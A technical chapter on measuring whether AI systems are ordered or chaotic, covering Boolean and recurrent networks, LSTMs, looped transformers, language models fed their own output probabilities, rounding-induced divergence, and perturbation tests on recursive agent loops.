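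Canalizing rules thus stabilize both the basins and the attractors, but they stabilize the basins more. This is probably because canalizing rules are biased. They tend to output mostly 0s or mostly 1s, which holds many units at the same value on every attractor. The attractors then differ in only a few units, so a single flip can more easily lead from one to another. In random nested canalizing networks, the gap between basin and attractor stability correlated almost perfectly with the amount of bias. All these results are for synchronous updating.

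Bavisetty and colleagues argue that cells are therefore closer to the border than Park and colleagues suggest. A gap of three percentage points seems too small to overturn the earlier result, but its direction matters when testing an AI system. A test that disturbs the system only from fresh starts could overestimate how stable it is once it has settled.

### Boolean networks trained on tasks

Gene networks give only indirect evidence about what training does. A more direct test is to train Boolean networks on a task and see which regime suits them. Early support for the idea that computation works best at the "edge of chaos" came from an experiment on cellular automata, which are Boolean networks with regular wiring and the same rule for every unit. But Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber got very different results from a similar experiment in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*,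 and they suggest that the original interpretation was wrong.

Villegas, Ruiz-Franco and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic noise and deviations from criticality in Boolean gene-regulatory networks*, trained networks of 6 to 64 units, with three input units and one output unit. Units updated one at a time in random order. The hardest task was to report whether an odd number of the three input units were on. At each training step, the researchers rewired a few connections at random, adjusted the affected rules, and kept the changes only if the network did better. A network counted as trained once it made no mistakes in a long test. They kept the average number of inputs per unit, K, fixed during training and compared how long networks with different values of K took to learn.

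The networks that learned fastest had a K close to 2 and were slightly on the ordered side of the border. They were closer to the border when they were larger or the task was harder. Networks with other values of K also learned, but took longer. K hardly mattered for the easiest task, which was to output the opposite of one particular input.

Adding noise slowed learning and shifted the best networks clearly into the ordered regime. The noise gave each unit a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 of taking the wrong value at every update. Random changes to the wiring during training had a similar effect. The best value of K was never in the chaotic regime, with or without noise. Villegas and colleagues suggest that an ordered network compensates for noise by damping its effects.

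These tiny networks learned by trial and error, whereas modern AI models learn by small, calculated adjustments to billions of weights. The researchers expect harder tasks to favor networks closer to the border, even with noise. So the experiment gives no reason to assume that training will bring a large model to a growth factor of 1 or any other particular value.

The more useful finding for our purposes is that the trained networks responded more strongly to some disturbances than to others. At K = 2, flipping an input unit changed more than one other unit on average at the next step, while flipping an internal unit changed fewer than one. The task requires this difference because the output has to respond to a new input but should not change because of a stray error inside the network. The difference was not visible in the wiring, which still looked much like that of a random network after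 training.

We therefore can't infer a trained system's regime from its wiring density alone. We have to measure it, separately for disturbances to the system's inputs and to its internal state.

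## Testing recurrent networks and looped transformers

The neural network most similar to a Boolean network is a recurrent network of sign units. Each unit has the value +1 or −1. At each step, a unit multiplies the values of all N units by its own fixed random weights, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the sum as its next value. We can calculate how damage spreads in this network much as we did for Kauffman's, but the result is more extreme.

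### Sign units

Suppose two copies of the network differ in a fraction d of their units. We can picture each state as an arrow in N dimensions. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is the share of units that agree minus the share that differ, or 1 − 2d. A unit's weights form a third arrow, and the sign of the unit's sum depends on which side of the plane perpendicular to that arrow the state lies. If the weights are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero, the plane is equally likely to have any orientation. The probability that it passes between the two states is the angle between them divided by π, so

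d(t+1) = (1/π) arccos(1 − 2d(t))

For small d, this is about (2/π)√d. The square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself, so tiny differences grow enormously. A difference of 0.01 percent becomes about 0.6 percent after one step, 5 percent after two and 14 percent after three. It eventually reaches 50 percent, the difference between two unrelated states. (As in Derrida and Pomeau's calculation, applying the formula repeatedly assumes new weights at every step.)

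If a single unit differs, d is 1/N, and about (2/π)√N units differ one step later. This is about 64 units in a network of 10,000 and 640 in a network of a million. The growth factor increases without limit as the network gets larger, so the Lyapunov exponent of an infinitely large network is infinite. *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (Bauer, Keup and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for sign units that update at random times. If each unit receives input from only K others, and K is large, one flip changes about (2/π)√K units. For K = 100 this is about 6, far fewer than the 50 that unbiased random rules would give, but the network is still clearly chaotic.

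This result requires positive and negative weights to balance. Verzelli, Livi and Alippi (2018), in *A Characterization of the Edge of Criticality in Binary Echo State Networks*, studied sign units whose weights are all +1 or −1. When most weights are positive, most units take the same value, so each unit's summed input is far from zero and flipping one input rarely changes the sum's sign. By their formula, a network with k inputs per unit is chaotic only while the share of positive weights is within 1/√(2k) of one half. For 22 inputs, the border is at about 65 percent positive weights. Their simulations of 1,000 units agreed well with the formula.

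### Smooth units and the gain

In most neural networks, a unit's output changes smoothly with its input, often following the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Suppose the units' summed inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and differ by a thousandth between two copies of a network. Each tanh unit's outputs then differ by at most a thousandth. Most sign units have the same output in both copies, but about one in 2,500 has a sum so close to zero that its output is −1 in one copy and 1 in the other. Across 2,500 units, the squared distance between the two state vectors is therefore at most 0.0025 with tanh units and about 4 with sign units.

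A smooth network can therefore be ordered or chaotic, depending on the size of its weights. If the weights are random with a standard deviation of g/√N, g is called the gain. While activity is low, tanh returns its input almost unchanged, and each step multiplies the length of a typical small difference by about g. If g is below 1, all activity and all differences shrink to zero. If g is above 1, activity grows until the flat ends of tanh limit it, and a large network becomes chaotic. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers calculated this transition in 1988 for networks that change in continuous time.

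An outside signal can make a chaotic network ordered. According to Bauer and colleagues, a smooth network in continuous time is chaotic only if g² times the average squared output of its units exceeds the variance of a unit's total input. Tanh outputs stay between -1 and 1, so the first quantity can't exceed g², while a stronger signal keeps raising the variance of the input. The network therefore cannot be chaotic once the variance of the signal alone is above g².

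This happens because the signal drives units to the flat ends of the curve, where a small change in a unit's summed input hardly changes its output. We can check this for a network that updates in steps, using an S-shaped curve very close to tanh that makes the averages easy to calculate. With a gain of 1.5 and no signal, a small difference between two copies of the network grows by about 7 percent per step. If each unit also receives its own random signal with a standard deviation of 1, identical in both copies, the difference shrinks by about 11 percent per step.

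Verzelli and colleagues found something similar for sign units. The region they classified as chaotic shrank when all units received the same signal and grew when each unit received its own noise. But they classified the regime by how evenly the units split between +1 and −1. A shared signal pushes units to the same side, and separate noise evens out the split. Both effects occur whether or not damage spreads, so a test that compares two copies of the network would be more convincing.

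### Reservoir computing near the border

Reservoir computing uses a recurrent network, called the reservoir, whose random weights stay fixed. Only a final layer that reads the units' values is trained. A 2020 study by Carroll, cited in the review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found that reservoirs can perform best away from the border between order and chaos. Many researchers have expected them to work best near the border, because the input's effect soon fades in an ordered reservoir and a chaotic one scrambles the input.

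*The connectivity degree controls the difficulty in reservoir design* (2024) tested how well random Boolean reservoirs of up to 10,000 threshold units could reproduce a random signal from up to 18 steps earlier and predict a fluctuating time series 10 steps ahead. Reservoirs with three or four inputs per unit did best, and four was best for the hardest version of each task.

The study calls the link between criticality and performance "rather loose". With four inputs and mostly negative weights, reservoirs scored almost zero on the hardest memory task in the main critical region. They did best close to an even balance of positive and negative weights, where most runs looked irregular and a few were periodic. At an exactly even balance, performance collapsed because the reservoir's internal weights were so large that the input no longer mattered.

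Earlier work cited in the study found that binary reservoirs perform well over a narrower range of settings than smooth ones, and that their performance drops quickly as K rises. The square-root formula suggests that this happens because extra inputs make a sign unit more sensitive. Shrinking all its weights does not reduce that sensitivity, since the sign of the sum stays the same. In a smooth network, smaller weights can compensate for extra inputs.

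### Reliable computation in a chaotic network

Bauer and colleagues showed that a chaotic network of sign units can still classify images. They used photographs of cars and planes to set the network's starting state, let each unit update about three times on average, and trained a final layer to tell the two apart. With about 4,000 training images, the network classified 80 percent of new images correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A single layer of similar units without recurrence did equally well, so there is no sign that chaos improved accuracy.

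The formula for d shows how this is possible. One step multiplies a difference of 0.01 percent by 64, but raises a difference of 25 percent only to 33 percent. Two nearly identical images therefore soon produce clearly different states, while images that were less similar to begin with still produce less similar states for a while. A final layer can use these coarse similarities even if nobody could predict the individual units. It has to use them early, because once the difference is near 50 percent, each step removes about a third of the remaining similarity.

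Bauer and colleagues also found that the sensitivity to tiny differences makes the final layer rely less on any single example, just as assuming noisy training labels would. So a positive Lyapunov exponent does not by itself show that a network's output is unreliable. We also need to know how long the network runs and which differences its output depends on.

### Testing a trained LSTM

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, measured the regime of an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and forgets. It had 60 hidden units and learned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The test, which they repeated after every pass through the training data, goes as follows:

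1. Feed the same review, cut or padded to 500 tokens, to two copies of the network.
2. Add a small random vector to the hidden vector of one copy.
3. Replace all further input with zeros and let both copies run for about 1,100 more steps.
4. Measure the distance between their hidden vectors, and average its logarithm over 500 reviews.
5. Estimate the Lyapunov exponent over a limited number of steps, here 1,000, starting from a difference of 10⁻⁷.

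For the last step, Wei and colleagues use Benettin's method. They repeatedly record how much the difference has grown and then shrink it back to its original size, which keeps it small enough for the exponent to have its usual meaning.

The final distance alone can be a misleading measure of chaos. Jalan and colleagues point out that in a chaotic network the distance levels off at the size of the attractor, so a weakly chaotic network with a large attractor can score higher than a strongly chaotic one with a small attractor. The distance can also be large in an ordered network that settles slowly. Wei and colleagues treat distances below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ as zero, but a disturbance of length 0.001 would still end above that threshold if it shrank by less than about 0.7 percent per step. The exponent would be negative in this case, so there is good reason to measure both the distance and the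 exponent.

An LSTM's state includes a memory cell as well as the hidden vector, but the test doesn't disturb the memory cell directly or compare it between the copies. The hidden vector depends on the tanh of the memory cell, so when the cell's values are large, two different cells can give almost the same hidden vector. Comparing both vectors would be safer.

Removing the input isolates the network's own dynamics. But input can suppress chaos, so a network that is chaotic after the review ends may be ordered while processing it. To see how the network behaves in use, we should also run the test with both copies still receiving the same realistic input.

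### How training changed the regime

The LSTM was ordered at first. For roughly the first 50 passes through the training data (epochs), runs from all 500 reviews ended at mostly the same state. Between epochs 50 and 100 they ended at one of two states, and at epoch 114 the network became chaotic. Its error on unseen reviews was lowest at that epoch, when it classified 88 percent of them correctly. Two more training runs with different random seeds did best at epochs 120 and 190, again when the network first became chaotic.

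Wei and colleagues deliberately trained the network to epoch 1,000, long after it had begun to overfit. From about epoch 500, the test loss (a measure of error that also penalizes confidence in wrong answers) repeatedly climbed and then dropped within a single epoch. Most drops coincided with a switch from chaos to order. Accuracy changed much less, because the main change was in how confident the network was in answers it was already getting wrong.

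Their explanation is that the weights kept growing because nothing in the training limited their size, which was much like slowly raising the gain. This makes the match at epoch 114 harder to interpret. Larger weights could cause both chaos and overfitting, in which case the best epoch would lie near the border even if the border itself had no benefit. Small networks and networks with a low learning rate sometimes stayed ordered throughout training. So training can move a network across the border, but we cannot assume that a trained network is close to it.

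### Why a looped transformer can forget its prompt

Order can be a problem in a looped transformer. Suppose each pass through the block at least halves the distance between any two states. The block is then a contraction, a function that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, which every run approaches from any starting state.

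A loop whose state is a single number x, updated on each pass by the rule x′ = 0.5x + 1, approaches 2 from any starting value. If the prompt only sets that starting value, its influence halves with every pass and falls to about a millionth of its original size after 20 passes. If the loop reads a prompt u again on every pass, the rule becomes x′ = 0.5x + u. The state then approaches 2u from any starting value, so the result depends on the prompt but not on where the loop started.

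Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, calls this rereading "recall" (it is also known as input injection). Labovich proves that without recall, for almost all values of the weights, a loop has only isolated fixed points, even if it is not a contraction. The prompt can then only select from a fixed list of results, by determining which basin the run starts in. A slight change to the prompt usually doesn't change the result, so training gets little signal about how to improve the selection. With recall, the fixed point can move smoothly as the prompt changes.

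Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and running sums of bits. For the sums, the models trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on 512-bit strings. Without recall, every model scored zero. Rescaling the state after each pass also helped, because it shrinks differences and makes fixed points easier to reach. The best model with rescaling beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

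The stability conditions in these proofs are local. They guarantee that a run converges if it comes close enough to the fixed point, but they don't determine the size of the basin. A run from a particular prompt may never reach the fixed point, which can also be a wrong answer.

### Models that settle and models that drift

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on 256 grade-school math problems for up to 128 passes. In three of the models, the state after each layer of the block soon stopped changing from one pass to the next for the vast majority of tokens. Different layers settled at different points, so the state followed the same closed path on every pass. A full pass returned the state to where it started, so that state is a fixed point of the whole block.

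To analyze why some loops settle, Blayney and colleagues use a formula from Prairie, Novack and colleagues' *Parcae* (2026):

h′ = Ah + Be + R(h, e)

Here h is the current state, e is the processed prompt, A and B are matrices, and R contains all the nonlinear parts, such as attention. Without R, the state converges whenever the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

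| Model | Rereads the prompt on every pass | State over 128 passes | Spectral radius of A | Does the formula apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | no | keeps drifting | – | no |
| Huginn-0125 | yes | settles | 0.24 | no |
| Retrofitted Llama | yes | settles | 0.48 | yes |
| Parcae 770M | yes | settles | below 1 by design | yes |

The formula does not apply to Ouro and Huginn because they normalize the state inside the loop, so Huginn's value of 0.24 does not explain why it settles. In earlier tests, running Ouro for more passes than in training made its answers worse, while Huginn's answers stayed as good or improved.

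These models differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues also trained a set of 140-million-parameter models with A replaced by a single number. Training used 8 passes on average and never more than 16. With the number at 0.25, the quality of the models' text predictions stayed consistent beyond 16 passes. At 1.0, the state kept growing, and the predictions got worse beyond 16 passes.

We have to track the length of the state as well as its direction, because such growth can look like convergence when we measure direction alone. In untrained models that did not reread the prompt, the state of one design grew without limit, yet it seemed to settle when Blayney and colleagues compared only its direction with that of a late state, used as an approximate fixed point. Each pass changed the direction less and less because the amount it added was small compared with the total.

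### What Parcae's constraint guarantees

Prairie and colleagues designed Parcae so that the spectral radius of A is always below 1. A is a diagonal matrix whose entries have the form e^(−s), where s is positive, so training can change the entries but never raise them to 1. Prairie and colleagues compared Parcae with earlier looped designs at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. Parcae trained successfully at all five rates, a model that normalizes its state at the two lowest, and an unconstrained model only at the lowest. In the unconstrained runs that failed, the spectral radius of A had reached 1 or more.

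They then trained Parcae models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary transformers that had the same number of parameters and the same training data. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 19.1 for Parcae and 21.5 for the transformer at the smallest size, and 11.4 and 11.95 at the largest. Parcae used more computation per token because it passed through the loop eight times.

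Running Parcae for more passes after training improved its results, but the gains leveled off near the average number of passes used in training. A stable loop can thus run past that point without getting worse.

The constraint left some problems unsolved. With the constraint alone, a 140-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.97 after eight passes but 8.99 after one. Varying the number of passes within each training batch reduced the one-pass loss to 3.38. In larger runs, the loss still jumped late in training until Prairie and colleagues normalized the processed prompt.

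This is understandable, because the constraint covers only the linear part of the update. Suppose A is 0.5 and, near the fixed point, R adds another 0.8 times any small difference. Each pass through the whole block then multiplies the difference by 1.3, so the fixed point is unstable. The constraint does prevent unlimited growth if the other terms can add only a limited amount per pass. If they add at most M and A is 0.5, the state cannot keep growing beyond a size of 2M. But it could still cycle or be chaotic within that limit. Many Boolean networks are chaotic even though their states are always bounded.

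Even if the spectral radius of the whole block at a fixed point is below 1, small differences near that point may grow before they shrink. For example, the rules x′ = 0.5x + 10y and y′ = 0.5y have a spectral radius of 0.5, but a difference of 1 in y causes a difference of 10 in x after one pass. The difference in x is still above 1 after seven passes, so a model that stops after eight would leave little time for it to shrink.

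To test a looped transformer, we should run two copies on the same prompts, taken from actual use, and disturb the state of the whole block in one copy. We then track the difference between the copies, relative to the length of the state, after every pass up to the largest number the model will run.

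## Testing a language model that reads its own output probabilities

A looped transformer feeds back its internal state before it selects a word. In October 2026, Jones studied a loop that feeds back one stage later, using the average of the tokens' input vectors weighted by the model's output probabilities.

Soft Thinking, a published reasoning method, feeds similar averages back into the model so that it can keep several continuations open at once. Its context grows as it runs, whereas Jones's loop has a fixed window, so cycles and exponents have their exact mathematical meaning in that loop.

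The experimenter can change the temperature T and the strength of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at a middle layer. The main steering vector came from comparing the model's internal states on philosophical and everyday sentences. Random vectors of the same length caused at least as much chaos, so the philosophical content doesn't explain it.

### The derivative, factor by factor

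One step of the loop multiplies a very small difference between two copies by the derivative

DF = (1/T) Σ J

J is the network's own part: how far the model's final internal vector moves when its input vector moves. Σ is the covariance of the tokens' input vectors under the current probabilities. It is large when several tokens with very different vectors are competing, and zero when one token has all the probability. (Models with separate tables for input and output vectors need a slightly different Σ.)

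The temperature acts both through 1/T and through the probabilities in Σ. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one scores 1 higher than the other. If p is the probability of the higher-scoring token, a small increase in the score difference raises p by p(1 − p)/T times that increase.

| Temperature | Leader's probability | Rise in probability per unit of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |
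| 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The response is weak at both low and high temperatures, which is why chaos appears in between. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9, mixed with periodic behavior.

At high enough temperatures the loop is provably a contraction, so runs from different starting states converge. But the proof assumes the worst case at every step, so for the smallest model it applies only above a temperature of at least 2,700, which is far too high to locate the real border between order and chaos. At low temperatures, chaos is impossible only if the leading token keeps a clear lead, because when the two scores are equal the response is 0.25/T, which grows without limit as T falls.

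Cycles and chaos also depend on the network. If the model passed its input straight through, every step would lower an energy, so a loop with a shared table of vectors could neither cycle nor be chaotic. Steering, however, seems to act mainly on the competition between tokens. In chaotic loops, the step from the final internal vector to the next average stretched relative differences about 13 times as much as in barely steered loops at the same temperature, while the network's contribution hardly changed.

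Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, isolates this competition by assuming that the network passes on a mixture of two tokens perfectly. If u is the difference between their weights, the unbiased case is

u′ = tanh(Lu/2)

where L measures how differently the two tokens rank their successors. Near an even mixture, the growth factor is L/2. When L is below 2, a 70/30 mixture and a 30/70 mixture both end up even. When L is above 2, whichever token leads takes over. At L = 4, for example, u settles at about 0.96 or −0.96, and small differences there shrink roughly sixfold per step. So a growth factor of 2 at one state leads to two stable attractors here, and not to chaos.

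In the full model as well, the stretching in single steps can be a misleading guide to stability. On one stable eight-step cycle, Jones found that every step stretched some direction, by a factor of 1.2 to 21, yet the complete cycle shrank every direction. Bounds based on the stretching in single steps gave the right sign of the exponent in 13 of 24 sampled loops, while bounds based on blocks of 16 steps did so in 22.

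### How many settings are chaotic

For each combination of temperature and steering strength, Jones ran the loop from the same start, discarded 300 steps, and measured the exponent over the next 300 by Benettin's method, with a starting difference of one millionth. Jones counted a setting as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the loop had no cycle of 32 steps or fewer.

In the most closely studied region of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, 30 percent of settings were chaotic. In a larger region around it, the share was 54 percent. But Jones chose both regions after looking at the scans. On a much wider grid, the share was 7 percent, so each of these numbers depends on the range of settings tested as well as on the model.

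The error rate of the labels depends on how long the loops are run. Over 2,000 steps, 86 of 96 chaotic labels held in the small region and 92 of 96 in the larger one, and all 192 periodic labels held. Over 100,000 steps, with 192 loops from each region, 26 percent of the loops labeled chaotic in the small region and 8 percent in the larger one turned out to be long transients. One loop became periodic only after 97,500 steps, so someone running it for 50 steps could treat it as chaotic.

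A chaotic loop can look periodic when judged by its text alone. Of the 182 chaotic loops along one line of settings, 65 had a most probable token that repeated in a fixed pattern for all 2,000 steps, even though the probabilities never repeated. Watching units A and B of the three-unit network without C causes the same problem.

Larger models are not reliably less chaotic. In a comparison Jones planned in advance, Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at 9 to 17 of 48 temperatures, depending on the prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B at 0 to 7. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic in 21 percent of a selected region, while Qwen2.5-72B was confirmed chaotic at only 6 of 1,024 settings. Without steering, however, the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models damped changes to the fed-back vector more strongly than the smaller ones.

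Which settings are chaotic depends mostly on the prompt. Jones mapped the wide grid for 19 prompts, three of which were random vectors with no text. For each prompt, between 5.9 and 14.9 percent of settings were chaotic. But the chaotic settings of the other prompts overlapped with those of the original prompt by 1 to 37 percent, and only 3 percent of settings were chaotic for at least half the prompts. We would therefore have to measure the regime again for each prompt.

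### Forecasts made in advance, and proofs

At one temperature, the loop can write "is it is it" indefinitely until the steering strength passes about 0.0628. There the stable two-step cycle meets an unstable one, and both vanish. Just beyond that point, the loop still slows down where the cycle used to be. Let u be its position along the slow direction, measured once per former cycle. Then, approximately,

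u′ = u + c + bu²

where c is proportional to the distance past the critical setting. Each round moves u only slightly when c and u are small, so a run that comes very close to the old cycle takes a long time to get past it. Jones computed b and c from the model's derivatives without fitting them to any observed passage. At the nearest tested distance the formula predicted 144 rounds, and at the farthest 14. Both were exactly right.

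For a stricter test, Jones located four other settings where a cycle vanishes and made 48 forecasts before running the loops. Forty-two forecasts came within one round of the measured time. All six misses were at one setting, where the loop passed through faster than predicted, by 3 to 5 percent. This total is slightly weaker evidence because the forecast that scored 24 out of 24 in the first stage was the secondary one. Jones made it the main forecast only for the second stage, where it scored 18 out of 24.

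These runs started at chosen points in the slow region. When a loop entered the region on its own, the formula required the measured entry point as an input, and some individual crossings still differed from the forecast by as much as 71 percent. So the theory predicts the crossing well but does not predict where it will begin.

Jones also proved that three stable cycles exist in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. One cycle has eight steps. The other two have two and three steps and exist at the same temperature and steering strength, so the starting vector alone can determine whether the model writes "is it" or keeps starting paragraphs with "The existence". All three cycles are attractors in the full mathematical sense for this model's stored weights. The proved parts of their basins are extremely small, with a radius of about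 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ for the three-step cycle. No such proof exists for the chaotic loops.

### Rounding as a source of damage

Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. In practice, the batch size varies with the load on the server, according to a passage that Willison quotes. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts. When the test used software whose sums do not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

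Batching thus introduces a tiny disturbance, so nobody has to inject one. Jones ran the same loops twice from the same start in 64-bit arithmetic (float64, about 16 digits), changing only how the software batched them.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1,500 steps | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| Loops tested | 192 | 192 |
| States moved more than 1 percent apart | 190 | 10 |
| Text differed within the last 500 steps | 173 | 7 |

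The chaotic loops separated at about the time predicted from their exponents, with a median ratio of 0.91 between the two times. In a control with unchanged matrix shapes, every pair of runs stayed identical to the last bit. Across three larger models, all 68 chaotic loops separated, but only 1 of 68 periodic loops did. This is good evidence that the regime determines whether the feedback amplifies rounding errors.

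Models usually run in lower precision, though. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, nearly all the runs diverged within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers near 1 are almost 1 percent apart, so the smallest disturbance is much larger than in float64. A loop that settles into a stable cycle in float64 may therefore not be reproducible on a production server.

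Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied where such errors begin. They ran slightly shifted input vectors through Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in single passes, without a loop. In 32-bit arithmetic (float32), shifts below roughly 10⁻¹⁰ usually left the final internal vector unchanged. Somewhat larger shifts either died out in the early layers or grew abruptly, almost regardless of their direction. For much larger shifts, the model's real response to the shift was larger than the rounding error.

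Islam and colleagues call the middle range chaotic, but "chaos" is a poor name for it because nothing is fed back, so there is no growth from one iteration to the next to measure. Most of the tiny input changes in this range had no effect, while a few caused small jumps. Dividing a small jump by a much smaller input change gives an enormous sensitivity. Averaging over 100 slightly noisy passes lowered one estimate from above 900 to about 600, near the theoretical value of 615, so rounding noise accounted for much of the excess. That noise can still change a word when two tokens are almost tied. At an input constructed to produce such a tie, the top-ranked token differed between neighboring points 10⁻¹⁰ apart in about 16 percent of cases.

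### When the answers change

Jones gave two models 96 additions of two-digit numbers, using a short version of Soft Thinking with its growing context. Each problem ran once alone and once alongside three others. Between the two runs, the 0.5B model changed 56 percent of its answers at a temperature of 1, but it got only 23 of the 96 right to begin with. The 7B model changed 55 percent at a temperature of 1.6. At 2.5, the models got 90 and 96 right, and neither changed any answers.

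In a further test on 128 additions, Jones replaced the model's stored values and scores with those of a reference run before every step, so that rounding differences could not carry over. The share of changed answers fell from 47 to 0.8 percent in the smaller model and from 41 percent to zero in the larger one, so feedback had caused almost all the changes.

Results on grade-school math problems were similar. Qwen2.5-7B with Soft Thinking's published settings solved at most 30 percent of them and changed 21 percent of its answers when the batch size changed. With ordinary step-by-step generation that always chose the most probable token, it solved 89 percent and changed 2.3 percent. Three models trained for reasoning changed 15 to 29 percent of their Soft Thinking answers, nearly all on problems where the model hit a length limit. On problems the models finished within the limit, only 3 of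 480 answers changed. A longer limit did not eliminate the changes in the one model that Jones retested, so the rate for completed reasoning remains uncertain.

The chaotic regime did not make ordinary answers less accurate. On 4,000 multiplication problems, accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower for prompts whose loops were chaotic. But these prompts were also harder, and after adjusting for difficulty, their accuracy was 0.15 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 1.7. There was also no clear difference in accuracy when slight steering moved the same prompt from one regime to the other.

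### Does divergence over one answer show chaos?

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied ordinary text generation in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that always chose the most probable token. They made tiny changes to the vectors of the prompt and compared the model's internal states between runs. In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs first produced the same words, and the distance between their states sometimes shrank, but it jumped once a token differed. Exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly, and the researchers conclude that they cannot give a robust overall Lyapunov exponent. They still regard the jumps, together with other patterns in the internal states, as signs of chaos.

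The model is certainly sensitive to small changes, but sensitivity alone doesn't establish chaos. A small change can also make a lasting difference by sending a run to another stable attractor, as flipping A did in the three-unit network.

The transformer's design gives another reason for doubt. In ordinary generation, only the chosen token is fed back into the model's first layer. As long as two runs choose the same tokens, a difference between them can reach later positions only through attention, and each such step moves it up a layer. This model has 28 layers, so the difference can pass through at most 28, however long the text gets. Until the runs choose different tokens, the difference therefore cannot keep growing exponentially from token to token.

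Alternatively, the small difference may stay small and change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. If the difference grows exponentially, a disturbance ten times smaller delays the first changed token by a fixed number of steps. If near ties are the cause, it makes a change at any given token about ten times less likely. The main experiments by Jaca and colleagues used disturbances that differed in size by at most a factor of two, which is too narrow a range to distinguish the two explanations.

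*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the near-tie explanation. The study ran models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, again always choosing the most probable token. In bfloat16, a 7B reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In float32, neither accuracy nor answer length varied.

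Float32 rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller than those of bfloat16. If differences grew by even 1 percent per token, the smaller errors would delay the separation by only about 1,100 tokens, and these answers can be many thousands of tokens long. Yuan and colleagues also found that runs diverged where the two most likely tokens had nearly equal probabilities, in one case 46.65 and 46.64 percent. A few float32 runs did diverge on other problems, as expected if near ties are rare.

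Jaca and colleagues showed that attention carries the disturbance. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With a medium window, they often stayed together too, because the altered prompt left the window before any token had changed. With a large window, they separated late.

The fixed-window loop has no such waiting period. It feeds a continuous vector back into the bottom of the model at every step, so even a difference too small to change any word can grow. It also has no expanding context and no random choice of tokens. Lengthening the window made chaos more common in Qwen2.5-7B. Jones found chaos at more than four in five temperatures when the model read its last 8 or 16 averages, up from one in three when it read only the last one.

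A ring of tokens that Vera Zúñiga built in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) shows most clearly how much a result depends on the loop. The model repeatedly replaces each token after reading its neighbors, like a Boolean network that updates one unit at a time. Two copies of the ring share the same random draws, and differences between them count as damage. At low temperatures, the ring had a sharp transition between damage that died out and damage that survived, with the exponents of directed percolation. But the ordered phase was mostly the newline token filling the ring, and the transition disappeared with a different kind of language model suited to filling in gaps. In ordinary generation, a changed token persisted in all 96 trials because nothing ever replaces it.

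The Boolean shortcut, the annealed approximation, also failed on the ring. Vera Zúñiga measured the model's sensitivity to single tokens and put it into the approximation, but the result did not predict how fast damage grew across 33 versions of the model with parts removed. To find out whether a measured exponent comes from the model or from the loop around it, Zúñiga recommends changing first the loop and then the model, keeping the other fixed each time.

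## Testing an agent that reads its own text

Most agents feed the words a model has picked back into it, rather than the model's probabilities. Because the picking is partly random, a test has to allow for identical copies of an agent diverging even when none of them has been disturbed.

### Injecting text into one of two copies

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* reports such a test on loops of 30 steps, mostly with OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. The procedure is as follows:

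1. Start two copies of the loop from the same text and let them settle.
2. At a fixed step, insert a measured number of tokens into one copy and leave the other alone.
3. Run both copies to the end.
4. Turn the recent text of each run into a vector with an embedding model, and sort the vectors into clusters.
5. Note each copy's cluster before the injection, just after it and at the end.

Raw switching is the share of pairs whose two copies end in different clusters. The stochastic floor is the same share for pairs where neither copy received an injection, and net switching is raw switching minus this floor. Persistent escape counts only the runs that the injection immediately moved to another cluster and that were still outside their old cluster at the end.

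The study's summary compares a disturbed run with its undisturbed twin, but its formal definition of raw switching compares the run's cluster after the injection with its cluster before. The floor for the first comparison is how often two undisturbed runs land in different clusters, and the floor for the second is how often an undisturbed run leaves its earlier cluster. These two rates can differ a lot.

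Net switching can also be zero when the injection has a very large effect. Suppose undisturbed runs end in pattern A or pattern B with equal probability, and the injection sends every run to A. A disturbed run then differs from its undisturbed twin half the time, but two undisturbed runs also differ half the time, so net switching is zero even though the injection fully determines the outcome. Comparing how often each pattern occurs with and without the injection would reveal the effect.

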